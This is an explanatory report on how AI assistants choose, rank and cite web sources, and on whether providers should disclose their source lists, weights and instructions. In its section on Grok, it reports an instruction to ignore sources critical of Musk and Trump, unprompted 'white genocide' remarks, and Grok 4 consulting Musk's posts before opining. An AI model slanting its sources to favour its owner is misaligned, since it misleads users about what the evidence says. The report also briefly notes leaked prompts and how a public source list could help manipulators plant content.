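# Disclosure of How AI Assistants Choose Their Web Sources

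## How an assistant chooses web pages, and what could be disclosed

AI assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini often search the web before writing an answer. The provider, the company that runs the assistant for the public, sets rules that affect which websites the search can reach, which pages get more weight and which ones are linked beside the answer. Most of these rules are unpublished. The audience is large. Google reported in *New opportunities, control and insights for website owners* that in June 2026 AI Overviews, the summaries among its search results, had more than 2.5 billion monthly users, and AI Mode, its conversational search, had more than one billion.

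Publishers have an interest in knowing why an assistant passes over their pages, and users have an interest in knowing which sources its answers rely on. People disagree about whether providers should disclose their rules for choosing pages to either group. The disagreement is easier to follow with some idea of where those rules apply, because an assistant chooses pages in several stages and a rule can affect any of them.

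### One question, step by step

An assistant asked whether sertraline, an antidepressant, is safe in pregnancy may answer from what the model learned in training, without retrieval (finding and reading web pages while answering a question). According to Anthropic's *Web search tool*, a guide for developers, Claude searches when a request depends on current or changing information and answers directly when it can draw on stable knowledge, such as science fundamentals. The sertraline question involves both, since the basic pharmacology is old but official advice may have changed recently. *From Prompt to Recommendation* (Tannenbaum, 2026), a paper from a company that measures brands' visibility in AI answers, found that in a small sample, ChatGPT issued observable search queries for 18 of 23 commercial prompts but only 2 of 55 informational ones. A list of approved sites has no effect when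 the assistant doesn't search, but a source policy can also influence whether it searches, because developers can give Claude written instructions to search more or less readily.

If the assistant does search, it seldom uses the user's own words. According to OpenAI's *Searching the web with ChatGPT*, ChatGPT typically rewrites a question into one or more targeted queries when it uses outside search companies, and it may use the user's location and saved memories to write them. Google calls it "query fan-out" when a model generates a set of related queries at once. The sertraline question might become one query about birth defects and another about current prescribing guidance.

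*Understanding ChatGPT Citations* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) counted these queries in the data streams behind ChatGPT's answers. GPT-5.3 Instant averaged 1.06 queries per answer and GPT-5.4 Thinking averaged 11.82, though on different sets of questions. For GPT-5.4 Thinking, 25.1% of first-round queries and 54.7% of later ones contained the operator "site:", which restricts a search to a single website. Such a query works as a one-site allowlist that the model writes while answering. The query alone does not show whether an instruction or the model's training produced it, and the provider may have no document that names the chosen site.

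The queries go to an index, a stored and searchable copy or summary of web pages. Google owns its index, but a provider can also rent one. OpenAI, for example, says it may send queries from ChatGPT's business and education users to Microsoft's Bing search engine. The supplier of a rented index decides which pages to remove and how to rank the rest, and the provider may be unable to disclose those decisions even if it wants to.

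Websites can influence what the index holds. Most use a public file, robots.txt, to tell crawlers (programs that fetch pages automatically) where they may go. Google's generative AI features can display a site only if it is included in them through a setting in Google's tool for site owners. Publishers also supply material under contract. Fortune (2024) reported that OpenAI had secured agreements with The Atlantic, The Wall Street Journal and Vox to include their content in ChatGPT's search results, and MarTech's *ChatGPT search officially launches* quotes OpenAI on content "provided directly by our partners". Such a licensing feed ensures that the material is available but does not by itself raise its ranking, although a provider could write a rule that did.

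Filters then remove some candidates. OpenAI lets developers who build on its models supply up to 100 allowed domains or up to 100 blocked ones. In its sample code for a question about the diabetes drug semaglutide, the allowed sites are two research databases, PubMed and ClinicalTrials.gov, along with those of the World Health Organization and two US agencies, the CDC and the FDA. The blocked sites are Reddit, Quora and Wikipedia. This is an example for developers, not evidence that ChatGPT itself applies a similar list to the sertraline question. Blocking may also be unreliable. In a post on OpenAI's developer forum, *Web_search filters.blocked_domains appears to be ignored in some cases*, one developer reported that blocked domains still appeared among the sources in 13 of 213 tests. Recent versions of Anthropic's tool also let Claude create a filter for a single answer, by writing and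 running a short program that discards irrelevant results before the rest reach the model.

The provider then ranks the remaining pages. It can give a site or class of sites a numerical weight, and it can rerank, or sort a shortlist again by another method. On its help page, OpenAI mentions only "multiple factors" meant to surface relevant, reliable information. Google describes "an even higher bar" for sources on topics where the quality of information is critical, which surely include drugs in pregnancy. It calls these "Your Money or Your Life" topics.

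The order of the search results matters a good deal. In *What Drives AI Citations?*, Chen and Koudas (2026) put 651 questions about US home internet service to a small OpenAI model through its developer interface. The model consulted an average of 26 pages per question and cited 3. It cited 43.8% of the pages that its search ranked first and 3.5% of those ranked 11 to 20. About 97% of the pages it retrieved were not in Google's top 50 results for the same queries, so an outsider cannot use Google's ranking as a substitute. Questions about broadband differ greatly from questions about medicine, but the pattern held in a second set of questions about business software.

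Some models open pages after searching. OpenAI's reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before answering, can open a result, look for a phrase in it and then search again. A written instruction can steer both the searching and the reading.

The model ultimately receives text, often as extracts, and the amount varies. Among the extracts that Jiang and colleagues collected from GPT-5.3 Instant, 16.5% of the cited ones had at least 500 characters, compared with 1.5% of the uncited ones, but length may simply correlate with other qualities of a page. Chen and Koudas tested the effect of order experimentally by rotating eight real sources through every position. OpenAI's model cited the same source in 60% of answers when it came first and 43% when it came last, while Google's model showed no such difference. The order of presentation therefore acts as a weight in OpenAI's model,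 whether or not anyone intended it to. A model may also have learned to favour certain sites during training, and that preference is not written down anywhere.

The last step is displaying citations. OpenAI's developer interface separates the citations in an answer from "sources", the complete list of addresses that the model consulted. A provider could set a rule for this step alone, so that the model reads a site but never cites it. Citations also don't reliably show how much a page influenced the answer. *From Citation Selection to Citation Absorption* (2026) treats whether a page is cited and how much it affects the answer as separate things to measure. For example, an FDA page linked under the sertraline answer may have supplied its main conclusion or almost nothing.

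### Retrieval sources and training data

Training data is the text a company used to build its model, usually months before a user asks about sertraline. Retrieval sources are the pages the assistant fetches to answer the question. A health leaflet can be in the training data without being a retrieval source, or the reverse. A provider could publish all its retrieval rules without revealing anything about its training data.

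OpenAI uses separate crawlers for training and search. GPTBot gathers pages that may be used in training, OAI-SearchBot serves ChatGPT's search, and a site can allow either one and block the other. Google's controls overlap more. In a letter to a UK parliamentary committee, Google explained that a single setting, Google-Extended, lets publishers keep their pages from being used both to improve its Gemini models and for "grounding" in the Gemini app, which means basing an answer on retrieved pages. A hospital that wanted to keep its leaflets out of training but available to Gemini's users could not do so with Google-Extended. A different control covers AI features inside Google Search, and Google notes that it has no effect on training.

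### Allowlists, blocklists and weights

Arguments about disclosure often run together rules that work in different ways. The main terms are these:

- An allowlist is a list of sites that alone may be used, or that get special treatment, for some kind of question.
- A blocklist is a list of sites that the provider excludes from retrieval or from citation.
- A weighting policy is any rule that raises or lowers a site's chance of being used without admitting or excluding it outright.

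A provider's source policy is all of these taken together, and the categories can overlap. For example, a provider that names fifty medical sites and boosts each one in the ranking has both an allowlist and a weighting policy. To disclose the full rule, it would have to publish both the names and the size of the boost.

If a court orders a provider to remove a site, that site belongs on the blocklist, because the definition covers any excluded site, whatever the reason. A published list that gave no reasons would include it alongside sites removed for spam, and readers could easily misjudge why either was removed. If the court instead ordered the company that rents out the index to remove the site, it would disappear from the assistant's answers without ever appearing on the provider's list.

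A site that blocks the crawler does not belong on the provider's blocklist, because the site itself made that choice, although a user sees the same gap. The provider still has to decide how far to honour the refusal. According to OpenAI's crawler page, sites that refuse OAI-SearchBot will not appear in ChatGPT's search answers, though they may still appear as navigational links. OpenAI's *Publishers and Developers*, a set of answers for site owners, adds that its Atlas browser may show the link and title of a page that blocks the crawler if the address came from another search company or another site. To prevent this, the owner must put a "noindex" tag on the page and let the crawler in to read it. When a user's request sends ChatGPT to a particular page, robots.txt rules may not apply.

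A health panel that draws only on public agencies uses an allowlist in the strict sense. An allowlist limits which sites can be used but does not check individual claims, so what it guarantees depends on the sites. An agency's domain contains the agency's own advice, whereas PubMed, which appears in OpenAI's sample list, indexes research papers by thousands of authors who disagree with one another.

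An instruction to prefer official pages is the hardest case to disclose fully. OpenAI's documentation includes a sample prompt that asks the model to prioritise peer-reviewed research and health organisations such as the WHO and CDC. This is a weighting policy because it excludes no sources, but it doesn't specify how much extra weight the preferred ones get. The provider could publish the full instruction and still not know how much it affects the choice of sources unless it ran the same questions with and without it.

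### Four forms of disclosure

Proposals for openness differ in what the provider would reveal and to whom.

| Form | What the provider reveals | Likely readers | In the sertraline case |
|---|---|---|---|
| List disclosure | The named sites and, where they exist, their weights | Publishers, journalists, researchers, marketers | Which agencies are on a health allowlist and which forums are on a blocklist |
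| Standards disclosure | The criteria for judging sources, without the resulting list or weights | Site owners, policy specialists, some users | That drug questions call for official or peer-reviewed sources |
| Confidential inspection | The source policy itself, but not to the public | Regulators, auditors, approved researchers | The full rules, with at most a summary of findings for everyone else |
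| Per-answer disclosure | The pages searched, read and cited for one answer | The person who asked, and researchers who collect many answers | The pages behind this answer, including those read but not cited |

A provider could adopt several of these measures together, but each leaves something undisclosed. Per-answer disclosure is the only one that most users would see without looking for it, but it cannot show a page that a blocklist removed before the search began. A published list would reveal that removal, but not a "site:" query that the model wrote for a particular answer. With published standards, a doctor could object to the criteria for drug questions but could not check whether the provider had applied them fairly to a given clinic's website. Inspectors could check that, but everyone else would have to trust the inspectors.

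Some readers of a public list would have bad intentions. Generative engine optimisation is the practice of making content more likely to appear in AI answers. Much of it is ordinary work, such as writing a clear page that answers a common question. It becomes manipulation when someone creates or changes web content to get it retrieved or cited more than its quality warrants. A maternity charity could use a list to find out that an assistant ignores its pages, but a supplement seller could use it to choose an approved site on which to plant an article. An official who dislikes a newspaper could check whether it is listed and complain if it is.

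The choice among the four forms therefore depends on how much more outsiders could check with each kind of information, compared with how much more it would help people who want to manipulate the results. This comparison assumes that a provider can describe its rules accurately, which is uncertain when the model writes some of the queries and filters anew for each answer.

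## What providers publish now, and what outsiders have found

AI companies tell website owners a good deal about how to get into an assistant's search results, but much less about how the assistant chooses among those results. Most of what outsiders know about that choice comes from data that ChatGPT sent to people's browsers in the summer of 2026 and from model instructions that leaked or that companies released under pressure.

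### The companies' own pages

OpenAI's *Transparency & content moderation*, dated May 2026, gives the fullest official account of how ChatGPT ranks pages. It says that language models evaluate web content for meaning, intent and relevance. Automated systems then decide which results to present, considering "factors like" the user's intent, relevance and recency. The wording implies other factors, and OpenAI doesn't say how much each one counts. When ChatGPT uses an outside search company, that company's ranking influences the order of the extra links in the sidebar.

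The same page comes closest to describing a blocklist. OpenAI may decline to show sites with illegal, harmful or sensitive content, such as exposed personal data or instructions for violence, and it lists blocking search results as one of the penalties for breaking its rules. It names no sites, but says it may notify the people affected and offers an appeal. The owner of a blocked site who received no notice might notice only a fall in visitors.

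OpenAI is more specific about its suppliers, at least for some customers. Its *ChatGPT search for Enterprise and Edu* says that those accounts use Microsoft's Bing and that ChatGPT for Healthcare does not, but it doesn't say what Healthcare uses instead. The same question could therefore be answered from different indexes depending on the type of account. For consumers, OpenAI has changed its list of suppliers without an announcement. In May 2025, Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Quietly Adds Shopify As A Shopping Search Partner* reported that OpenAI's help page had begun listing Shopify alongside Bing.

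Anthropic's guide for site owners, *Report, block, and remove content from Claude*, explains how to leave Claude's search results but not how to rank well in them. An owner can add a "noindex" tag, which tells Anthropic's search partners to leave a page out, or can prove ownership of an address and ask Anthropic to block it. The guide does not name the partners, but Anthropic names them in its list of subprocessors, the outside companies that handle customers' data. In March 2025, the programmer Simon Willison pointed out in *Anthropic Trust Center* that Brave Search had joined that list. He then asked Claude to search for pelican facts, and its ten results matched Brave's exactly. StackPosture's *Anthropic subprocessors*, an independent record of such lists, still showed Brave in June 2026, along with TurboPuffer, a search database company.

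| What the company discloses | OpenAI (ChatGPT) | Anthropic (Claude) |
|---|---|---|
| Search supplier | Bing for Enterprise and Edu; refers consumers to its suppliers' privacy policies | Brave Search, in its list of subprocessors |
| Crawlers | OAI-SearchBot, GPTBot, ChatGPT-User and OAI-AdsBot | Claude-SearchBot, ClaudeBot and Claude-User |
| Ranking criteria | General factors without weights | Its guide for site owners covers removal, not ranking |
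| Excluded sites | Categories of content, no names | Ways for owners to remove their own pages, no names |
| Instructions about sources | Withholds the text from users | Publishes a core prompt for some chats without web search |

Both companies describe their crawlers in more detail than anything else in the table. In February 2026, Anthropic revised its crawler page to explain what each crawler does and what happens when a site blocks it, according to Search Engine Roundtable's *Anthropic Updates Crawler Docs* (2026). Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic's Claude Bots Make Robots.txt Decisions More Granular* noted that blocking Claude-SearchBot may make a site less visible in Claude's results. This information helps publishers, but it covers only whether a page is available to be chosen.

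Google and Microsoft search their own indexes, so neither has a comparable main supplier to name. Both document their crawlers, Googlebot and Bingbot, and describe ranking in general terms. Microsoft's guidelines for Bing, which supplies its Copilot assistant, list ranking factors that include relevance, quality and credibility, freshness, and page load time. Perplexity, whose main product is an AI search assistant, has documented two crawlers. PerplexityBot gathers pages for its search results, and Perplexity-User fetches a page when it is needed to answer a user's question. xAI has been unusually open about the instructions it gives its assistant, Grok. It began publishing Grok's system prompts in 2025, after two embarrassing episodes.

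Companies name their sources more readily when one supplier serves one kind of question. An earlier help page, OpenAI's *ChatGPT Search*, told users that predictions about the 2026 World Cup might come from Kalshi, a prediction market, and would always carry its name. OpenAI also names OpenTable, Resy and Yelp as its sources for restaurant reservations. Specialised academic assistants go further and advertise the collection they search. Elicit and Consensus, which answer questions from research papers, both say they draw on Semantic Scholar, a free database of scholarly literature. A researcher can then find out which journals the database lacks, but not why one paper ranks above another.

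### Claude's published prompts

A system prompt is the standing text that a provider places before every conversation. Anthropic publishes system prompts for Claude's apps, but they disclose little about how Claude chooses web sources. According to Anthropic's *System prompts*, the published version applies to "some chats with web search turned off", and Anthropic does not publish the versions for chats with search on.

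Willison (2026), in *Claude's new system prompt really doesn't want to reproduce song lyrics*, found one small exception. The prompt for Claude Fable 5.1 directs people who ask about illegal drugs to harm-reduction sites, and gives dancesafe.org, tripsit.me and psychonautwiki.org as examples. Willison checked every earlier Claude prompt on record and found no other address outside Anthropic's own sites. Because Anthropic has published this preference, anyone who thinks one of the three sites is unreliable can object.

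Willison also asked Claude about an instruction he could not find in the published text. Claude replied that other blocks follow the core prompt, depending on which features are on, and that one contains its web search and citation guidelines. Models can be wrong about their own instructions, but this answer fits Anthropic's statement that the search versions are unpublished.

An older set of those guidelines leaked. In *Highlights from the Claude 4 system prompt*, Willison (2025) counted 6,471 tokens of search instructions, or several thousand words, in a copy posted online by someone well known for extracting prompts. The passages he discusses tell Claude to make more than five tool calls for complex questions and to look in a company's connected files when relevant. Many are copyright warnings, including a limit of one quotation of fewer than 15 words per answer. The passages do not name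 the search engine. The leak is a year and a half old and comes from a model Anthropic has since replaced several times, so it is poor evidence of Claude's current search instructions.

### The ChatGPT pipeline labels

In June 2026 Suganthan Mohanadasan, a search-marketing consultant in Dubai, used his browser's developer tools to read the data that ChatGPT sent along with its answers. His *How ChatGPT Actually Picks Sources* describes a field called `result_source`, which accompanied every web result but was not shown in the ordinary interface. Its value was always "bright", "oxylabs", "serp" or "labrador". The first two appear to refer to Bright Data and Oxylabs, rival companies that collect data from websites and sell it. "Serp", short for "search engine results page", was used mostly for news results.

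According to Mohanadasan, labrador appeared beside Reuters, The Guardian, The Wall Street Journal, Wikipedia and other well-known names, and several of those publishers had contracts with OpenAI. He called it an allowlist and wrote that it "looks like a licensed tier", closed to anyone who did not own a national newspaper. If he had been right, OpenAI would have been running a secret allowlist that publishers could join only by contract, the sort of rule that worries advocates of disclosure. Search Engine Land's *ChatGPT citations change when hidden search pipelines switch* repeated his description of labrador as a collection of established publishers and reference sites.

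He had about 1,240 source records, all from one paid account and mostly from questions about software and technology. He warned readers not to rely on his percentages, but his error was in how he interpreted the label.

Two other people soon reported different results. Simone De Palma, who had a free account in Italy, saw the label labrador on every publisher ChatGPT cited, including small Italian sites. David Konitzny, in Germany, found a fifth value, "bing", on a review of lawn mowers. Mohanadasan asked ChatGPT about the same review and received the same page labelled bright. Across his last 30 conversations, he counted 558 results labelled bright, 21 labrador, 16 serp and none bing.

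Mohanadasan withdrew the closed-tier reading of the label in *ChatGPT Changed How It Picks Sources*. Search Engine Journal's *ChatGPT's Search Index Serves Small Sites Too, Data Shows* dates the withdrawal to 14 July. He now wrote that the label identified the system that had fetched a page for a particular user in a particular week, not the page's quality.

Bigger samples support the correction. In *What can we learn from ChatGPT Search Sources?*, Green ran 1,000 prompts up to ten times each and completed 9,946 runs. Labrador was the main source in 88.1% of them and bright in 9.9%, almost the reverse of Mohanadasan's count. The main source changed between runs for 11.6% of the prompts, and when it did, the overlap between the pages in different runs fell from 0.273 to 0.149.

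That drop suggests the pipeline affects which sites an answer can draw on, but it probably overstates the effect. Green found that prompts about current events were more likely to use something other than labrador, and results for such prompts may change quickly whatever the pipeline. He also collected all his data through Bright Data, the company behind one of the labels, so his figures describe sessions run by that service, not by ordinary users.

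Resoneo's *What ChatGPT pulls, what it shows, what it cites* (2026) explains why the early reports disagreed. Resoneo, a French search consultancy, captured 1,249 answers in July, 760 of them with labels. On free accounts in the fast "instant" mode, labrador supplied nearly all results for questions with stable answers and about half for questions about live events. On paid accounts in the slower "thinking" mode, 74.6% of 16,407 results came through bright and 23.6% through labrador. De Palma and Mohanadasan had both read their results correctly, but they saw different mixes because they had different kinds of account.

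Resoneo concluded that labrador is OpenAI's in-house index, supplemented with press feeds, scientific repositories and material from partner platforms. To identify bright, Resoneo repeated ChatGPT's queries on Google and Bing. A third of bright's pages were on Google's first page of results, and one in twenty were on Bing's. For pages that were on Google, nine in ten titles matched Google's version character for character, including where Google had cut them off. This is strong evidence that bright delivered scraped Google results.

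The "bing" label is less certain. Jérôme Salomon of the search company Oncrawl saw it on 93.7% of sources from a Team account in June, while Resoneo never saw it on its own accounts. Resoneo suspects an arrangement between OpenAI and Microsoft for Team customers. This is plausible because OpenAI says it sends Enterprise and Edu searches to Bing, though Team is a separate plan.

#### Did a contract make any difference?

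Within labrador, Resoneo found that results from hundreds of outlets without an OpenAI contract had the same format, length and freshness as results from outlets with one. A publisher evidently does not need a contract to get into the index. Search Engine Journal pointed out that neither Mohanadasan nor Resoneo examined whether a contract helps a page get cited.

Resoneo's own data show one clear difference between sites, in how many words of an answer may paraphrase each source. When Resoneo sent queries through OpenAI's developer interface, each result came with such a limit, which was 200 words by default. Eleven domains had a limit of 100, and all belonged to publishers known to have contracts, including Le Monde and The Wall Street Journal. A third group, including The Guardian and Bloomberg, had a limit of 25, which Resoneo could not explain. That group included publishers with and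 without contracts.

The cap on paraphrase shows that OpenAI has rules for particular named sites that it hasn't published, though the cap is not a weighting policy, because it does not change a site's chance of being chosen. In March, Resoneo had published a leaked text that it identified as ChatGPT's system prompt. The text contained the same default of 200 words and exempted reddit.com from the caps on quotation and paraphrase. The leaked text and the later measurements agree, which makes both more credible.

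Contracts may also affect how an article reaches ChatGPT. Reuters was the most common news site in the answers that Resoneo captured from the app, with 120 appearances, but ten dedicated requests through the developer interface returned no Reuters pages. Salomon's explanation is that partners can send articles directly to OpenAI, without waiting for a crawler. If so, a publisher cannot judge from its server records how often ChatGPT uses its work.

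In the same captures, OpenAI lists every page ChatGPT retrieved in the "Sources" panel, but puts about nine in ten under a "More" heading at the bottom, where they are harder to see. Papers from the preprint server arXiv came up more than 2,600 times in Resoneo's data, and ChatGPT cited ten of them. Resoneo believes ChatGPT uses such pages to develop its answer and then shows the reader more ordinary ones. The counts are consistent with that, but also with the model not using most of the preprints it receives.

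#### After the labels disappeared

On 21 July OpenAI stopped sending the `result_source` field. Resoneo noted that this was two days after the dismissal of Google's complaint against SerpApi, a company that sells scraped search results, but said it had no evidence of a link. Since then, Resoneo has had to infer the pipeline from the form of each result. For example, Labrador passes on full titles and about 200 characters of text, while scraped Google results have shorter titles that often end in an ellipsis. In Search Engine Land's *Inside ChatGPT's retrieval stack*, Resoneo co-founder Olivier de Segonzac says this method is about 98% accurate.

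His article also shows how quickly the July findings became outdated. Resoneo had told readers that free accounts do not use reasoning. By mid-August, reasoning appeared in 96.7% of free instant answers, up from 0.6%, and free users had a new "Think" mode. That mode retrieved about as many pages as paid thinking at medium effort but took roughly three quarters of them from labrador, whereas the paid version took three quarters from scraped Google results. Within six weeks, the July rule that thinking relies on Google was wrong for free users.

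Nearly everyone who studied the labels has a commercial interest in the subject. Mohanadasan's agency helps companies appear in AI answers, Resoneo sells search consulting and gives away the browser extension that collected its data, and Search Engine Land belongs to Semrush, which makes marketing software. They benefit when ChatGPT's workings seem important and hard to understand. These interests mattered less before 21 July, because anyone with a browser could repeat the check, and two people who did so produced the correction. The figures are now harder to verify, and Resoneo's own accounts are sometimes inconsistent. The longest labrador title is 977 characters in its study but 289 in de Segonzac's article.

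### A hidden message about sources

Mohanadasan also found that ChatGPT's conversations contained two messages hidden from users, `identity_prompt` and `sources_and_filters_prompt`. This finding outlasted his first theory. OpenAI removes the messages' text before it reaches the browser, so outsiders know only their names.

Mohanadasan believes the second message tells ChatGPT to look for official sources on factual questions. His evidence is that "official" appeared 17 times in ChatGPT's searches in the conversations he examined, in queries such as "AhrefsBot official". Those searches point to a preference for official pages, but training or a different instruction could explain it equally well, as with the "site:" queries. The message's name could also refer to the menu in which users select the sources ChatGPT may consult, and the message might simply pass that selection on to the model.

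Outsiders could settle the matter only by reading the message itself, and OpenAI could replace it at any time without retraining the model. Even an outsider who correctly reconstructed the message from ChatGPT's behaviour would not know how long the reconstruction would stay correct.

### Grok's instructions

Users saw one of Grok's instructions about sources in February 2025, when they asked Grok 3 who spread the most misinformation on X, the social network owned by Elon Musk, who also founded xAI. The model's displayed reasoning included an instruction to ignore all sources that mention Musk or Donald Trump spreading misinformation. Igor Babuschkin, an xAI co-founder, confirmed that the instruction was real. He blamed an employee who had added it without asking anyone, and xAI removed it.

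Because Babuschkin confirmed the instruction, the evidence for it is much firmer than any evidence about ChatGPT's hidden message. The instruction also doesn't fit neatly into the usual categories, because it excluded pages from any site based on what they claimed about two people. xAI could have published a complete and truthful list of blocked sites without revealing it.

xAI began to publish Grok's system prompts in May 2025. By then Grok had started to bring up "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations, and xAI had attributed this to another unauthorised change. Publication makes such a change easier to notice, provided that the published text is the text in use.

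Publishing Grok's system prompt did not prevent the next controversy. After xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025, users who asked for its views on contested subjects such as the Israeli-Palestinian conflict saw it search X for Musk's posts before answering. No one found an instruction to do this in the system prompt, so even a close reader of the prompt would have had little reason to expect it. xAI said that the model, when asked for an opinion, reasoned that it had none of its own and looked up what xAI or Musk had said. The company then changed the prompt to discourage this.

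### The Surge AI lists

The only leak to contain lists of permitted and barred sites concerned model training, not web search. In July 2025, Business Insider reported on a spreadsheet that Surge AI, a company that supplies human workers to train AI models, had left open to the public. It listed more than a hundred sites that people working on Anthropic's models could use and several dozen that they could not. The permitted sites included Bloomberg and the New England Journal of Medicine, and the barred sites included The New York Times and Reddit. Anthropic said that it had not known about the document.

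The lists governed what workers could use when they wrote and judged training material, and did not stop Claude from retrieving or citing a barred site. Without that context, a reader could easily mistake the spreadsheet for Claude's source policy and conclude that Claude distrusts The New York Times. Copyright is also a likelier reason for the exclusions than low quality, because publishers object strongly to the use of their work in training. Reddit had sued Anthropic over its data only a month earlier. The lists could still have had an indirect effect if the model learned to favour the kinds of sources its trainers used, but the spreadsheet cannot show whether that happened.

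Mohanadasan had faced the same difficulty with labrador. In each case the leaked material was authentic, but outsiders had no explanation of what it was for. A provider can easily supply one. OpenAI could have prevented the mistake by saying in one sentence that labrador was its own index and that sites needed no contract to be in it, which would have given spammers almost no help. Instead, OpenAI removed the label, and a small publisher that wants to know which pipeline delivers its pages now has to rely on a consultant's classifier.

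## The case for publishing source lists and weights

A small publisher that suspects an assistant of ignoring its pages has no official list to check. Supporters of disclosure argue that a company that chooses its assistant's sources is doing an editor's job, and that its choices affect what many people believe. If the rule for choosing sources is secret, the company can favour business partners or political allies unnoticed, and those who lose out cannot contest it. They therefore want the company to publish the rule, with the names of the sites and any weights attached to them.

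Most of the researchers and campaigners whose evidence is used to argue for publishing source lists and weights ask only for transparency in general, or for something narrower, such as labels on answers.

### Choosing sources as an editorial act

The Institute for Public Policy Research (IPPR), a centre-left British think tank, accuses AI companies of "making invisible editorial choices" in its report *AI's got news for you*. The idea is also common among academics. *Auditing LLM Editorial Bias in News Media Exposure* (Minici, Consonni and colleagues, 2025) says that AI models already have "editorial policies" of their own. It begins with a 1945 US Supreme Court opinion, which held that right conclusions are more likely to come from "a multitude of tongues" than from "any kind of authoritative selection".

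Newspapers, however, do not publish rankings of the sources their reporters trust, and a law requiring them to do so would look like interference with the press. If choosing sources is an editorial act, AI providers can claim an editor's freedom to do it in private.

Advocates can answer that a newspaper's choices are visible in the paper itself, since all readers of an edition see the same front page and can complain about what is missing. An assistant writes a separate answer for each person, so only the provider can see its selection as a whole. This is a good answer, but it supports less than disclosing the list. A provider could publish how often its assistant cited each outlet last month, the equivalent of the front page, without revealing the rules behind those counts.

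### What the audits found

Minici and colleagues estimate that between 1.3% and 5% of queries to AI models seek news. They put ChatGPT's traffic in 2025 at more than 2.5 billion messages a day, so even the low estimate implies over 30 million news requests a day.

To see which outlets such requests return, they asked GPT-4o-Mini, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash for the ten latest articles on each of 24 topics, from the Gaza war to sea-level rise, every evening for a week in May 2025. They also looked up the same topics on Google News. Google News showed an average of 19.8 different outlets per topic, compared with 15.2 for Gemini, 13.1 for Claude and 11.1 for GPT-4o-Mini, though the difference from Gemini was not statistically significant. Claude linked unusually often to official bodies and campaign groups, such as the White House and the American Civil Liberties Union. Based on ratings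 from Media Bias/Fact Check, a website that grades news outlets, GPT-4o-Mini's and Claude's sources leaned further right than Google News's, and Gemini's slightly further left. Adding invented details about the user's age, sex, wealth and politics made no significant difference.

*News Source Citing Patterns in AI Search Systems* (Yang, 2025) studied responses to real users' questions on a website where visitors compare answers from two models and pick the better one. Between March and May 2025, 12 models from OpenAI, Perplexity and Google produced 366,087 citations there, 9% of them to news outlets. The top twenty outlets received 67.3% of the OpenAI models' news citations, and Reuters alone received 22.8%. The top twenty received 31.9% at Google and 28.5% at Perplexity.

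Yang found that right-leaning outlets made up 0.3% of news citations from OpenAI's models, 0.8% from Google's and 1.2% from Perplexity's. Left-leaning outlets made up between 14.5% and 26.3%. The classification depends on whether Democrats or Republicans shared an outlet's links on Twitter, and it puts CNN and The New York Times in the centre. Yang did not run the same questions through an ordinary search engine, so these figures can't show whether the models added a slant or passed on one already in the search results.

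The largest audit, *The Rise of AI Search* (Aral, Li and Zuo, 2026), compared AI search results with ordinary ones. It ran the same 12,000 queries in 2024 and 2025 across 243 countries and collected 2.8 million results. The only AI search product it studied was Google's AI Overviews. Compared with the ordinary results, the Overviews linked to significantly more low-credibility sources, more right-leaning and centrist ones, and fewer little-visited sites.

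Zhou, Proserpio and Goli (2026), in *LLMs as Gatekeepers*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion about quality. They used estimates of the visits that ChatGPT, Perplexity, Gemini, Claude and Grok sent to 8,082 news and media sites. In 2025, these visits went to sites that were more factual than those people reached from search engines.

| Audit | Comparison | Political lean | Source quality |
|---|---|---|---|
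| Minici and colleagues | Three models with Google News | GPT-4o-Mini and Claude further right, Gemini slightly further left | GPT-4o-Mini higher, Claude slightly lower, Gemini about the same |
| Yang | Models from three companies with each other | Far more left-leaning than right-leaning outlets | About 90% or more of rated citations went to high-quality outlets |
| Aral and colleagues | AI Overviews with ordinary Google results | Further right and more centrist | Lower |
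| Zhou and colleagues | Visits from five assistants with visits from search | Similar on average, Claude further left | Higher |

These results are less contradictory than they look, because the audits examined different products and measured different things, such as links in AI Overviews or visits from ChatGPT. The three audits that used Google News or ordinary search as a baseline all found that assistants favour a narrower range of sites, although the size of the effect varied. Advocates of disclosure can rely on that finding, but not on any general claim that assistants lean left or right.

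None of the four audits measured what people came to believe, but there is some indirect evidence. Aral and colleagues cite a Pew Research Center survey in which users clicked an ordinary result on 8% of visits when Google showed an AI summary and on 15% when it did not. In their own experiment, adding references made people trust an AI answer more, even when the references were wrong. People evidently accept citations without checking them, but that doesn't show that citing The Guardian instead of The Telegraph changes anyone's mind.

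### Skewed results and skewed rules

An assistant could lean to one side even if its provider used no allowlist, blocklist or weights, because outlets decide whether to admit its crawlers. Zhou and colleagues used web archives to reconstruct which sites blocked AI crawlers between 2022 and 2025. Of their 8,082 sites, 3,224 had blocked at least one assistant. Large, factual, and centrist or left-leaning sites were more likely to do so. As these sites blocked crawlers, the pages still available to ChatGPT and Perplexity became less factual and more right-leaning on average, without any change in either company's rules.

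Blocking is a poor explanation for the low-credibility sources in AI Overviews, because during the audit publishers could not leave the Overviews without harming their place in Google's ordinary results. The cause is probably something in how Google builds the Overviews, which could be a weight on certain sites or a preference for pages that answer a question in one short passage.

Balanced citations also don't prove that an assistant weights its sources evenly. If OpenAI noticed its pool of pages drifting to the right and boosted the remaining left-leaning outlets to compensate, ChatGPT's citations would look balanced even though its weights favored those outlets.

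Yang concedes that an observational study of a "black-box" system cannot identify causes, and asks companies to disclose more about how their systems work. The best reply for advocates of list disclosure is that outsiders have a reason to ask for the selection rule if they cannot tell whether bias comes from the rule or from the pages available.

The reply works only for preferences that someone has written down. *Understanding political bias and information transparency in the age of AI* (2026), a blog post by the co-author of a study of ChatGPT's searches, describes asking ChatGPT to judge the sources it had used. ChatGPT read Wikipedia often but rarely cited it, and usually called it untrustworthy. Because these judgments were consistent across trials, the post infers a "shadow" mechanism that came from training. A model's stated opinion of a source may have little to do with why it chose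 that source. But if the inference is right, ChatGPT has a learned preference that would not appear on any list OpenAI could publish.

Sometimes the result is so lopsided that a rule is the only plausible explanation. Aral and colleagues found that in 2024, AI Overviews answered 51% of health queries but only 1% of queries about Covid. A year later, AI Overviews answered 66% of the Covid queries, but showed references in only half of those answers, compared with 92% for other subjects. The team connects the change to an order that Donald Trump signed in January 2025 to end government efforts against online misinformation. They cannot date the change that closely because they ran only one round of queries each year, and Google was extending AI Overviews to almost every subject at the time. Still, the 2024 gap is very hard to explain unless Google was deliberately holding back on Covid.

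Google's rule for whether its AI would answer a search is a good example of a consequential decision that outsiders discovered only by running thousands of searches twice. It is a weaker example of why companies should publish source lists, because it didn't determine which sites the AI would use. Google could have published every allowlist, blocklist and weight it had without mentioning this rule.

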